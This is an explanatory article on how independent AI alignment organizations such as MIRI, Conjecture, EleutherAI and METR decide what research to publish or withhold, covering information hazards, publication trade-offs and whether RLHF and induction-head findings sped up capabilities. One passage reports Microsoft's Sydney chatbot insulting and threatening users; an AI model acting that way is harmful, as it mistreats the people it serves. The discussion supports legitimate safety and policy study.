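# Secrecy and disclosure policies at independent alignment organizations

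## What alignment organizations choose to publish or withhold

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some alignment researchers work at independent organizations, which are small nonprofits and start-ups outside the companies that build the most powerful systems. These organizations have to decide whether to publish what they find, while most academic researchers take publication for granted. A disclosure policy specifies which results, programs and models an organization releases, who receives them, and who makes the decision.

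Deciding what to publish is hard because alignment research lies close to capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build. Suppose a researcher trains many small language models to find out when in training they pick up a habit of deceiving users. She notices that changing the order of the training data gets a model to the same level of skill with half the computing power. She can now run twice as many safety experiments on the same budget, but the finding also helps every company that wants to build a larger model, and probably helps the company more because it has more computers. Faster training is a standard worry in the field. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) gives five examples of information to keep quiet, all of which concern ways to train networks faster.

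Not every alignment result would also help people build more capable AI. In November 2018, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrated the difference with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of a number between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. It keeps rounding errors within known limits but doesn't speed anything up, so its discoverer could safely tell everyone. Probability theory can't by itself recognize a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it, but it was central to how researchers arrived at machine learning. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment might resemble either one, and that it is very hard to predict what ideas will follow from an insight five or ten years later. His analogy shows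 that this kind of spillover is possible, but not how common it is.

### Four organizations

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, initially to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. It turned to alignment within about three years and took its present name in 2013. It now prioritizes persuading the public and policymakers that AI development should stop.

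EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server where Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao gathered people who wanted to build an open copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It incorporated as a nonprofit in early 2023. The group releases models, training data and software because it believes a handful of companies should not be the only ones able to study the technology.

Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour launched Conjecture in London in April 2022 with venture capital, and Leahy announced in March 2026 that the project was winding down. Conjecture was a for-profit company, but it belongs with the other three because its written secrecy policy became a reference point for nonprofits.

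METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) assesses what the most advanced AI systems can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It was incubated at the Alignment Research Center and became a standalone nonprofit in December 2023. Donations provide most of its funding. It accepts free use of AI companies' models but doesn't take money from them.

Leahy and Black helped found both EleutherAI, the most open of the four organizations, and Conjecture, one of the most guarded. EleutherAI also describes AI as potentially dangerous, so organizations that share this worry still disagree about openness. At its launch, Conjecture called its publication model "non-disclosure-by-default" but said in the same paragraph that it aimed to post regularly on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, after an internal review of each piece.

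### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary for this debate. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He left out false information because many of the ways it causes harm are obvious. The definition sets no threshold for harm, so a hazardous result can still be well worth publishing.

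Bostrom sorted hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, and proof that someone has already succeeded encourages others to try. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is public. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of possible methods to consider, and discussing the most potent ones shortens the search. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to information. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considered rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

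The worry about alignment research fits best under what Bostrom called a development hazard, in which progress in a field gives people new capabilities that have bad consequences, whether or not any particular enemy is waiting to use them. His main example is nuclear physics, including the early theoretical work that laid the foundations for the Manhattan Project. On this view, abstract work can be hazardous too, which matters for an organization like MIRI, whose output was mostly mathematics. His list of fields that might produce such hazards already included artificial intelligence.

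Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because information may be so beneficial that society still invests too little in finding and spreading it. When some response is needed, people can do less research of a certain kind, or publish more if the danger comes from incomplete information. He also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that scholars tend to think well of their own field, so outsiders should have a say in which fields to promote. An alignment organization can use his concept, but it has to justify withholding research on other grounds.

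The shortened word "infohazard" then picked up two meanings. It could refer to information that harms the person who learns it, such as a spoiler for a novel, or to information that leaves that person unharmed but threatens everybody else, such as the DNA sequence of smallpox. Yudkowsky's *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022) argued that one word should not cover both. Spoiler tags work because people in the middle of a novel want to avoid the ending, and might even pay a penny not to hear it. Someone who learns a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials could sell it, and so has no selfish reason to look away. Keeping that kind of information secret therefore depends entirely on whoever already holds it.

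Yudkowsky wanted to reserve "infohazard" for information that harms the person who hears it. For information that harms others, he tried "sociohazard" and "outfohazard" before settling on "exfohazard". Some writers adopted the word. LessWrong's *Information Hazards* page lists two posts by Thane Ruthenis, from 2022 and 2023, with "exfohazard" in the title, and *Can knowledge hurt you?*, an introductory essay, treats it as another name for what a writer called Sandberg terms external information hazards. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that people in biodefense already used "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense, and that the narrow sense was quite uncommon. Conjecture published its policy two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, noted that "infohazard" had been used in both senses, and kept the term. In alignment organizations, "infohazard" now mostly means information that speeds up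 AI capabilities.

### What an organization can withhold, and from whom

A research project can produce ideas, papers, code, datasets and model weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. An organization can release any of these without the others. A paper explains a method, but readers have to rebuild it themselves unless the organization also releases the code. Weights let anyone run and modify the trained model without paying to train it. In addition to the weights of its Pythia models, EleutherAI released the order of the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at intervals during training, so that outsiders can study the training process.

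The existence of a project can be a secret too. Conjecture's five examples are code, a technique, a theory that leads to techniques, the fact that Conjecture uses a published method for faster training, and the fact that it is interested in one. The last two are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense, since an outsider would learn which of the many published methods a competent team considers worth its time. METR warns its staff about similar slips. If an employee confirms that METR has no access to a certain model, listeners can draw conclusions by elimination. Meeting titles on the screens outside conference rooms can also leak a secret, as can an employee's forecasts on a public prediction market.

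Ideas are the hardest thing to keep secret. Conjecture preferred to restrict whole projects and code repositories, partly because people cannot keep track of a hundred secret ideas, and accepted that this would also restrict some harmless material. An organization can later release what it withholds today, but Conjecture told its staff to assume that anything they had made public would stay public.

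Unpublished work may be shared with other organizations or kept secret even from colleagues. Soares wrote that MIRI might share a given finding with other closed safety groups, or with groups that had strong security habits and a commitment to the common good. Conjecture had a category for information that could be shared among a few named groups, such as itself and Redwood Research, another alignment organization. An employee on a secret project at Conjecture could generally tell colleagues only that the work was secret, and ideally people with no need to know would not even know how many such projects there were. At METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what it writes.

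### Secrecy that a partner imposes

When Conjecture or MIRI withheld a result for fear of speeding up AI, the decision was its own to make and reverse. Much of METR's secrecy comes instead from having to protect what others share with it. AI developers, governments and other research groups sometimes give it access to unreleased models and proprietary information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which employees use with each other even when they all know which company built the model. The evaluation team works in its own secret copy of METR's software.

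METR is very secretive about which model it is currently testing, but it is fairly open about its testing methods. More of its staff can access its test tasks and infrastructure than know which model is being tested, and it eventually publishes much of this work.

It helps to judge the withholding of infohazards separately from company confidentiality. An organization that withholds a theorem as an infohazard fears what readers might do with it. A company that keeps its test results confidential may have commercial reasons unrelated to catastrophe, and the evaluator cannot lift the restriction alone. In exchange, the evaluator gets access it would otherwise lack. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR let the participating companies approve which non-public evidence it could disclose, but gave them no editorial control.

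### MIRI before 2018

For years MIRI worked much like an academic mathematics group. It published its first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in 2014. From 2013 to 2018 it concentrated on foundational problems, ran workshops for visiting researchers, and funded workshops held by other groups around the world. All of this depended on outsiders knowing what the problems were. The published results included logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and work on how agents can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other.

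Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although the work contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She said MIRI did something similar with timeless decision theory, an account of rational choice that she considered an even more extreme case. Salamon mentioned this in passing while explaining why MIRI can look strange from outside. She described no procedure and no result that failed the check, so her remark is better evidence of MIRI's caution than of a systematic review process.

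Soares added that under the earlier policy, researchers did this weighing before sharing an insight even with each other, so the burden fell on individuals as soon as they had an idea. He also observed in 2018 that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction. This is mild evidence that the caution had been unnecessary, though about two years is a short time to test a worry about what an idea might lead to in ten.

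In November 2018, MIRI's leaders announced that most of its results would from then on stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI had not been this secretive earlier because secrecy would have made it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get feedback, at a time when money was tighter and outreach was a larger part of its work. By 2018, its leaders thought it could manage these difficulties.

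## Weighing the benefit of publishing against the harm

Researchers need to learn how to align a dangerously capable AI system before somebody builds one. Publishing a result can make both happen sooner, so an alignment organization deciding whether to publish has to guess which one the result would speed up more.

### A worked example

The expected benefit of publishing is the chance that others use the result for alignment, multiplied by the time it saves them. The expected harm is the chance that the result speeds up capabilities, multiplied by how much sooner dangerous AI then arrives. In a hypothetical case, a result has a 30% chance of saving alignment researchers two months, for an expected benefit of 0.6 months. It also has a 5% chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by six months, for an expected harm of 0.3 months, so publishing has a net benefit of 0.3 months. Publishing would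 break even if the chance of harm were 10%, and at 15% the expected harm would be 0.9 months, for a net loss of 0.3 months.

Whether publishing seems to do more good than harm can depend on small differences in the estimated chance that a result will help capabilities. A researcher may feel that this is unlikely without being able to say whether the chance is 5% or 15%. It is therefore important to know how often alignment research has sped up capabilities in the past, but people in the field disagree about this. The calculation also leaves out feedback, recruitment and reputation, all of which suffer when an organization doesn't publish.

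Someone else may find the result anyway. If another group is going to publish the same thing in a month, publishing today can move either date by at most a month. The benefit drops to 0.3 months (30% of one month) and the harm, even at the pessimistic 15%, drops to 0.15 months, so publishing now comes out ahead. If the other discoverer is a company that has already found the same training trick and kept it secret, publication gives that company nothing new, while alignment researchers still gain the full benefit.

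Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, object to part of this reasoning. They accept that publishing a finding does less harm if the people who would misuse it could work it out for themselves. But they think researchers should ignore the chance that another group will publish first and make the decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Otherwise ten groups with the same finding could each publish it on the grounds that one of the other nine was about to. This advice works best in a field that can agree on a rule and keep to it. If a rival is going to publish a month later regardless, withholding the finding delays alignment work by that month and prevents almost no harm.

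An organization can publish a result later but can't unpublish it, so waiting is valuable whenever the organization can learn something in the meantime. Suppose it can spend a few months testing whether the result speeds up capabilities, the test is always right, and the delay halves the benefit to alignment. The organization then publishes only if the test shows that the result is harmless.

| Chance of harm | Publish now | Test first | Never publish |
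|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.300 months | +0.285 months | 0 |
| 15% | −0.300 months | +0.255 months | 0 |

At 5%, testing first is nearly as good as publishing at once, and at 15% it is much better. For this reason, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who proposed a set of privacy principles in 2022, expected most secrecy to be temporary, with researchers keeping an idea private just long enough to test it on a limited problem. The advantage shrinks if the test is unreliable and disappears if nobody goes back to the withheld result.

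### Differential progress

The worked example applies an older idea, differential technological development, to a single result. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes this idea as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. Alignment researchers often speak of differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than dangerous capabilities.

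Some researchers compare benefit and harm as a ratio. Under one version, which a commenter put to Wentworth, research is good if it contains more alignment per unit of capabilities than the average of all AI research. Suppose the world produces one unit of alignment progress for every 20 units of capabilities, and a paper contributes one unit of alignment and ten of capabilities. The paper brings dangerous AI closer by the time the world would take to produce half a unit of alignment, so it passes with a net gain of half a unit. Since much research, such as work on computer hardware, contributes nothing to alignment, almost any paper with some alignment in it would pass. Wentworth didn't accept the rule, pointing out that it works only if units of progress add up and can replace one another.

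In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI distinguished research that must happen in sequence, because each step depends on the one before, from research that many people can do in parallel. In his toy model, aligning an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human-level abilities in all areas) takes 1,000 person-years of work. Nine hundred of these split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can be worked on at the same time, but each takes 25 years however many people join in, so the whole project takes at least 25 years.

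If alignment takes 25 years and AGI is 26 years away, the field has a year to spare. If a line of research completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years, AGI arrives a year before alignment is finished, and the field could have done the parallel work anyway. The two months saved in the worked example therefore count in full only if they bring forward the date when alignment is finished. They are worth nothing if they shorten a task that would not have delayed it, but the six months of lost calendar time still leave less time for every sequential task.

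Soares considered studies of how current AI systems behave mostly parallel work, because many people can do them at the same time. He considered theoretical work that depends on finding the right concepts more sequential. He thought mathematics and science had sometimes advanced only after a new generation learned a flawed framework well enough to replace it, and adding many researchers does little to speed that up. He expected only a handful of years between early AGI and disaster, so he rejected the common defense that a project helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. He thought most research defended this way did more harm than good.

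He was friendlier to the kind of abstract theory that MIRI pursued, as long as researchers didn't publish large advances likely to bring AGI closer. He said unusual ideas were less likely to speed up AI, but that any that did might speed it up a lot, because nobody else was about to have them, whereas somebody else would probably reach a mainstream idea within months or years. He urged caution about publishing either kind of work.

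Sequential steps also slow down other technologies. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers improving a robot factory. They have to identify, build and test a change, probably several times, and hiring more engineers can't remove those steps. A sufficiently accurate simulator could let them run tests in parallel, so the limit depends partly on the tools available. If capabilities research has long sequential steps too, then an alignment paper that helps only with its parallel parts would barely bring AGI forward. A commenter raised this possibility with Soares, but guessed that he thought building unaligned AGI required few or no such steps.

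Other commenters questioned whether alignment needs decades of sequential theory. One suggested that a practical craft might be enough if it stayed slightly ahead of each generation of AI, with already aligned systems helping to align the next. Another pointed out that engineering parallelizes well, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Favoring sequential work is also difficult in practice, because researchers have to know which sequential problems matter, and they may find that out only by doing a lot of parallel work first.

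Soares's conclusion follows from his numbers, but he chose them for illustration. The model shows that work with a favorable ratio of alignment to capabilities progress can still be a bad trade. It isn't evidence that the longest chain of alignment work takes 25 years instead of five.

### When disclosure helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe break down the harm of publishing, treated so far as a single number, by asking who could use a publication and for what. They wrote after OpenAI decided in February 2019 to delay releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn the vendor first and tell the public later.

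Those arguments work well for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding such flaws on their own, so keeping them secret protects users less than it seems to. Nuclear engineering is very different, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbors defend against one.

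Shevlane and Dafoe thought many misuses of AI would be harder to defend against than software flaws because they exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognize callers by voice, and a software update can't replace that habit. Detection software might help, but it could require surveillance of calls, and attackers can sometimes train their own systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security.

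The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply it but not skilled enough to have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone, and where it falls depends on what the release contains. A deep insight can help even very strong groups. Code matters more to weaker groups, because strong ones could write it themselves after reading the paper. Trained weights are most useful to people who can't afford the training. An organization can therefore publish the main idea of a result and withhold the code, although a paper often prompts other people to write it.

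Alignment organizations worry mostly about companies that build powerful AI carelessly, and much less about criminals. Shevlane and Dafoe focused on deliberate misuse, but they suggested that their framework could also cover careless users. With careless users, part of the defense is to fix the technology itself, as an alignment technique does. The same company can therefore be both the attacker and the defender, because it might use a published result to train a larger model, to make its model safer, or both. The outcome depends on what the company wants as well as what it learns. Shevlane and Dafoe also left out the general benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside monitoring of laboratories, so publishing could still be right when their analysis counts against it.

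### The unilateralist's curse

When several people hold the same result, any one of them can publish it, so in practice the person most optimistic about publishing decides. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this leads to too many releases even if everyone means well and nobody's judgment is biased toward publishing.

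Suppose N judges can each publish a result whose true value is V. Each judge estimates V with an independent random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If V is −1, publishing would do harm, and a judge publishes only if her error is greater than +1. If the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability p of such an error is about 16%. The result stays secret only if every judge decides against publishing, so the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is about 50% for four judges and 82% for ten.

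A majority vote works much better. With five judges, the result is published only if at least three of them badly overestimate it, which happens just 3% of the time.

All of these figures for groups assume that the judges' errors are independent. Alignment researchers read many of the same essays and talk to each other a lot, so their errors probably overlap. Overlap reduces both the added risk of letting any one judge publish alone and the protection a majority vote offers. If ten judges made exactly the same error, they would publish 16% of the time under either rule, just like a single judge.

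A vote on whether to publish dangerous information requires telling the voters what it is, so Bostrom and colleagues considered what people could do without talking to each other. A judge could imagine how the others would vote and publish only if she expected a majority to agree. She could also require a higher estimate of a result's value before publishing it, just as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below her own valuation because the winner has usually overestimated the prize. If the true values of possible releases also follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two judges and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, four judges would publish the harmful result about 9% of the time instead of 50%, and would still publish a result worth +1 about 94% of the time.

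The curse may matter less for alignment research than these numbers suggest. Wentworth observed that it applies only to ideas that many people have, and such ideas probably won't stay secret for long. It applies more clearly inside an organization where a dozen employees know about an unpublished result. A rule against employees publishing alone removes the problem there, but it doesn't stop an outsider who makes the same discovery from publishing it.

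History offers mixed evidence on whether people should defer to the group. Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859 and started a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland. But they concede that mavericks have often made progress that most of their contemporaries would have opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that scholars used to defer too much to authority, so the curse may once have pushed them in the right direction. Modern science rewards originality and being first, so there is less excessive deference for the curse to correct.

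### Rules for individual researchers

Few people will work out probabilities before every blog post or conversation, so alignment researchers have argued about simpler rules. Wentworth's principles start from the observation that nobody cares about most research. The median paper gets roughly zero citations from anyone but its authors, and turning a theoretical idea into a working system usually takes months and further insights. Developers know this, so they tend to ignore theory until they see an impressive demonstration or the idea comes from someone with a reputation. Wentworth concluded that alignment theorists could mostly publish freely if they avoided such demonstrations, weren't well known outside the field, and weren't working on anything that would advance capabilities directly or substantially.

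He wanted stricter secrecy for results that could improve capabilities right away. Even a handful of interested readers is too many for such a result, so the researcher shouldn't publish it and perhaps shouldn't tell anyone. Protection against spies is necessary only if a government is likely to pay attention and the result would allow a very large gain with little further work, which he hoped would be rare. He also warned researchers against assuming colleagues in the alignment community could safely hear everything, since those colleagues are no better than anyone else at telling which programs are dangerous to run.

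Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the mediocre majority of developers is the wrong group to worry about. A pioneer trying to build the first rocket ignores news about faster trains and searches obscure papers on heat-resistant tiles, because she already knows what she needs. Wentworth largely accepted this and said it weakened the defense that nobody cares. Another commenter thought the principle was self-defeating, since research that nobody notices can't help alignment either, and a field that avoids attention will struggle to attract talent. In the worked example, obscurity lowers both the 5% and the 30%.

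Obscurity also offers little protection from companies that train language models on web text, because they can collect posts that almost no one has read. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses whether researchers should stop publicly posting new ways that AI could cause harm and share them only with people who can act on them. One drawback it gives is that researchers outside the major organizations would lose access to the latest thinking about the risks they are trying to reduce.

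Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at the theoretical alignment organization Orthogonal, proposed a far stricter rule. *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) argued that basically all ideas about AI could be harmful if they spread, and that researchers should share them only in private with people they trust. Leake reasoned that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so a public idea is more likely to reach someone who will use it to build a dangerous system. Leake didn't accept that a small effect excuses publication, because many small harms add up. Since no system for sharing ideas privately existed, Leake advised researchers to keep their ideas to themselves, and suggested that anyone who found that too hard could stop thinking about AI and do something else.

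Leo Gao, a cofounder of EleutherAI, agreed that people should be careful but thought the proposal would substantially hurt alignment. In his view, it is very hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities much, and even harder to convince anyone that it works. He thought that high-level ideas are plentiful and that the value is in knowing which are correct. He also worried that researchers who are afraid to speak about capabilities become afraid to think about them.

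Another reply pointed out that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, and they were as skilled as the people already there, capabilities progress would speed up by less than 10%. If they instead stopped publishing and this slowed safety work by half, the loss would be much larger. The estimate of half is a guess, and the argument fails if safety research sometimes produces better capabilities ideas than capabilities research does. One participant offered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that helped OpenAI turn text predictors into useful assistants, as an example. The person who made the calculation was skeptical.

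Leake later explained that the post was meant partly to get people to weigh the decision at all, because many seemed to publish by default. Some critics shared that aim. One suggested that researchers form high-trust groups, such as research organizations, share results there first, and consider the outside effects before releasing them more widely. He added that many people at alignment organizations already worked this way.

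Researchers who share ideas privately also have to decide whose judgment of the danger to follow. Thane Ruthenis's *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (2023) proposes that researchers keep an idea private if the colleague who told them about it considers it dangerous, even if they think it's harmless. Ruthenis argues that if everyone spread whatever they personally thought harmless, either truly dangerous ideas would leak or researchers would stop talking to anyone who disagreed with them about the risks. The rule exempts ideas that researchers already knew or later discover for themselves, so nobody can stop them from discussing a familiar topic just by calling it dangerous.

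A commenter took this to mean that he couldn't discuss research Alice had done and described to him if Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it dangerous. That would give everyone a veto, and vetoes create the unilateralist's curse in reverse. On the same assumptions as before, if a release is truly worth +1 and any of ten people can block it, someone will wrongly block it 82% of the time. Ruthenis clarified that only the person who told you the idea can bind you, so Bob's objection wouldn't stop the commenter from discussing Alice's research.

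The commenter accepted the correction and restated the rule so that your duty to keep quiet ends on the date you would have learned the idea without her help. The narrower rule avoids the general veto, but it relies on people knowing where their ideas came from. A researcher who hears about a faster training method may drift toward related work, arrive at the same method a year later, and sincerely believe she found it herself. Ruthenis recognized this problem and therefore described people who follow the rule as only "mostly" safe to tell.

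## Whether alignment research has sped up AI capabilities

Secrecy slows alignment research, so it is justified only if publishing that research helps people build more powerful AI. The two most discussed and best-documented examples of this came from safety teams inside AI companies. OpenAI's team developed a training method that the company later used in ChatGPT, and Anthropic's team published a discovery about the inner workings of language models that academics then used to design faster ones. A secrecy policy at an independent organization like MIRI could not have prevented either.

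### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

After its first round of training, a language model continues a text with whatever its training data make likely, whether or not that helps the user. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to give answers people prefer. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people pick the better ones. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts those choices. In the usual version, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores, so people should prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

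Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full time in 2017. As Christiano (2023) recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, most machine learning researchers he talked to before then thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked so that people would move on to its deeper problems, such as what to do when the judges can't tell whether an answer is good. The first project succeeded in 2017. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, and it finished a version for language models in 2019. Christiano later took over and polished the method until it seemed ready for products, and other colleagues began applying it. He left at the start of 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

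OpenAI's own staff had invented much of RLHF, so the company didn't need a paper to learn about it. The argument is therefore mostly about whether safety researchers should have done the work, and partly about whether they should have published it. Know-how also spread when people changed jobs. Irving moved to DeepMind, and many of the people who built Anthropic's RLHF system had come from OpenAI.

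### How much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT

Christiano argued that RLHF had little effect on the commercial value of AI at the time, since simpler methods worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted this, was baffled to read it two months after ChatGPT's release. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

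Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use, at a time when the public didn't know how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that training a model to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

OpenAI had sold two models that allow a rough comparison. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show what a chatbot would have been like without any human feedback.

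A few weeks later Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some of its users. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as one outsider guessed, then perhaps RLHF was what made a chatbot good enough to sell. Another participant answered that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft had probably trained it badly. A third suggestion was that RLHF prevents many bad answers but does little to improve good ones. That would explain why average scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed while companies became much more willing to release chatbots.

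Habryka and Christiano were closer on the numbers than they first seemed. Habryka counted $10 billion out of a total of $200–500 billion a year, or 2–5%, and Christiano said he could probably agree with that. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was going more directly toward building AGI than most AI investment does and saw some chance of a much larger effect on the race between companies.

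These guesses cover all of ChatGPT's impact. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of it, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. That is well short of the six months assumed in the worked example. Christiano put his own contribution from 2017 to 2020, including early work on training language models, at a few tenths of a percent of AI progress, or a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. But neither man was a neutral judge, since Christiano was assessing his own work and Habryka had spent two years arguing that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

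They also disagreed about what would have happened without the safety researchers. Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he argued that Schulman, who specialized in reinforcement learning, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercialization. He said RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano's circle would be better evidence that the method was inevitable.

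Researchers developed RLHF early so that they could start sooner on the work that follows it, which is valuable if alignment requires a long series of steps that must be done in order. Christiano had hoped to build on RLHF with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He admitted that most of this follow-up work failed on models of GPT-3's size and that he had misjudged the scale it needed by about a factor of 100. He called this the most compelling argument against his work's impact, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else. He also thought that delay helps less than it seems to, because companies that fall behind what is possible later catch up in a rush.

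RLHF came out of safety research and was used to train ChatGPT. It probably made useful chatbots available sooner, but estimates of how much sooner are guesses that range from days to months.

### Induction heads and faster architectures

Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, small components of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in an article and "Ada" comes up again later, an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. Olsson's team argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text in its prompt. The finding showed alignment researchers how a real skill works inside a network, and it also gave engineers a test that any replacement for the standard design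 would have to pass.

Engineers wanted to replace the transformer, the standard design, because it needs a lot of computation to process long texts. It relies on attention, which compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the text quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models instead carry forward a running summary of fixed size. They need much less computation on long texts, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language than transformers.

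In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used two artificial tasks to find out why, and cited Olsson's team for the claim that these abilities matter. In the induction task, a model has to recall what followed a special symbol. In associative recall, it has to remember several pairs of letters and numbers and give the matching number when a letter comes up again. Existing state space models struggled with both, so Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, that could store earlier words and compare them with the current one. They then trained language models of about 125 million parameters and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

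| Type of layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

The older layers did far worse on the induction task than on recall, so their weakness showed most clearly on the test that came from interpretability research. H3 nearly caught up with the transformer. But when the models kept two ordinary attention layers, the older Gated State Spaces layer did almost as well as H3, and both mixtures beat the transformer. At this size, a developer who mixed in attention layers would have gained nearly as much with the older layer instead of H3.

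Two later papers continued this work. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalized H3 and based its design tests on interpretability research, including Olsson's. At 335 million parameters, its model matched a transformer with 20% less computation. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) used induction heads as one of two examples to explain why earlier state space models failed. Those models updated their summary the same way whatever the next word was. Mamba can keep or discard a word depending on what it is, and a Mamba model matched transformers twice its size. Tri Dao co-wrote all three papers, so they are better seen as one line of work than as three independent cases.

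These researchers might well have found the weakness without Anthropic. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient language models, traces work on associative recall to 1969 and artificial tests of it in neural networks to 2014. Fu and colleagues also took ideas from linear attention, an older approximation of attention that uses less compute. However, the older layers scored 78% and 86% on associative recall, which looks like a much smaller problem than a score of 6.8% on the induction task. The interpretability work plausibly made the problem obvious sooner, but nobody has estimated by how much.

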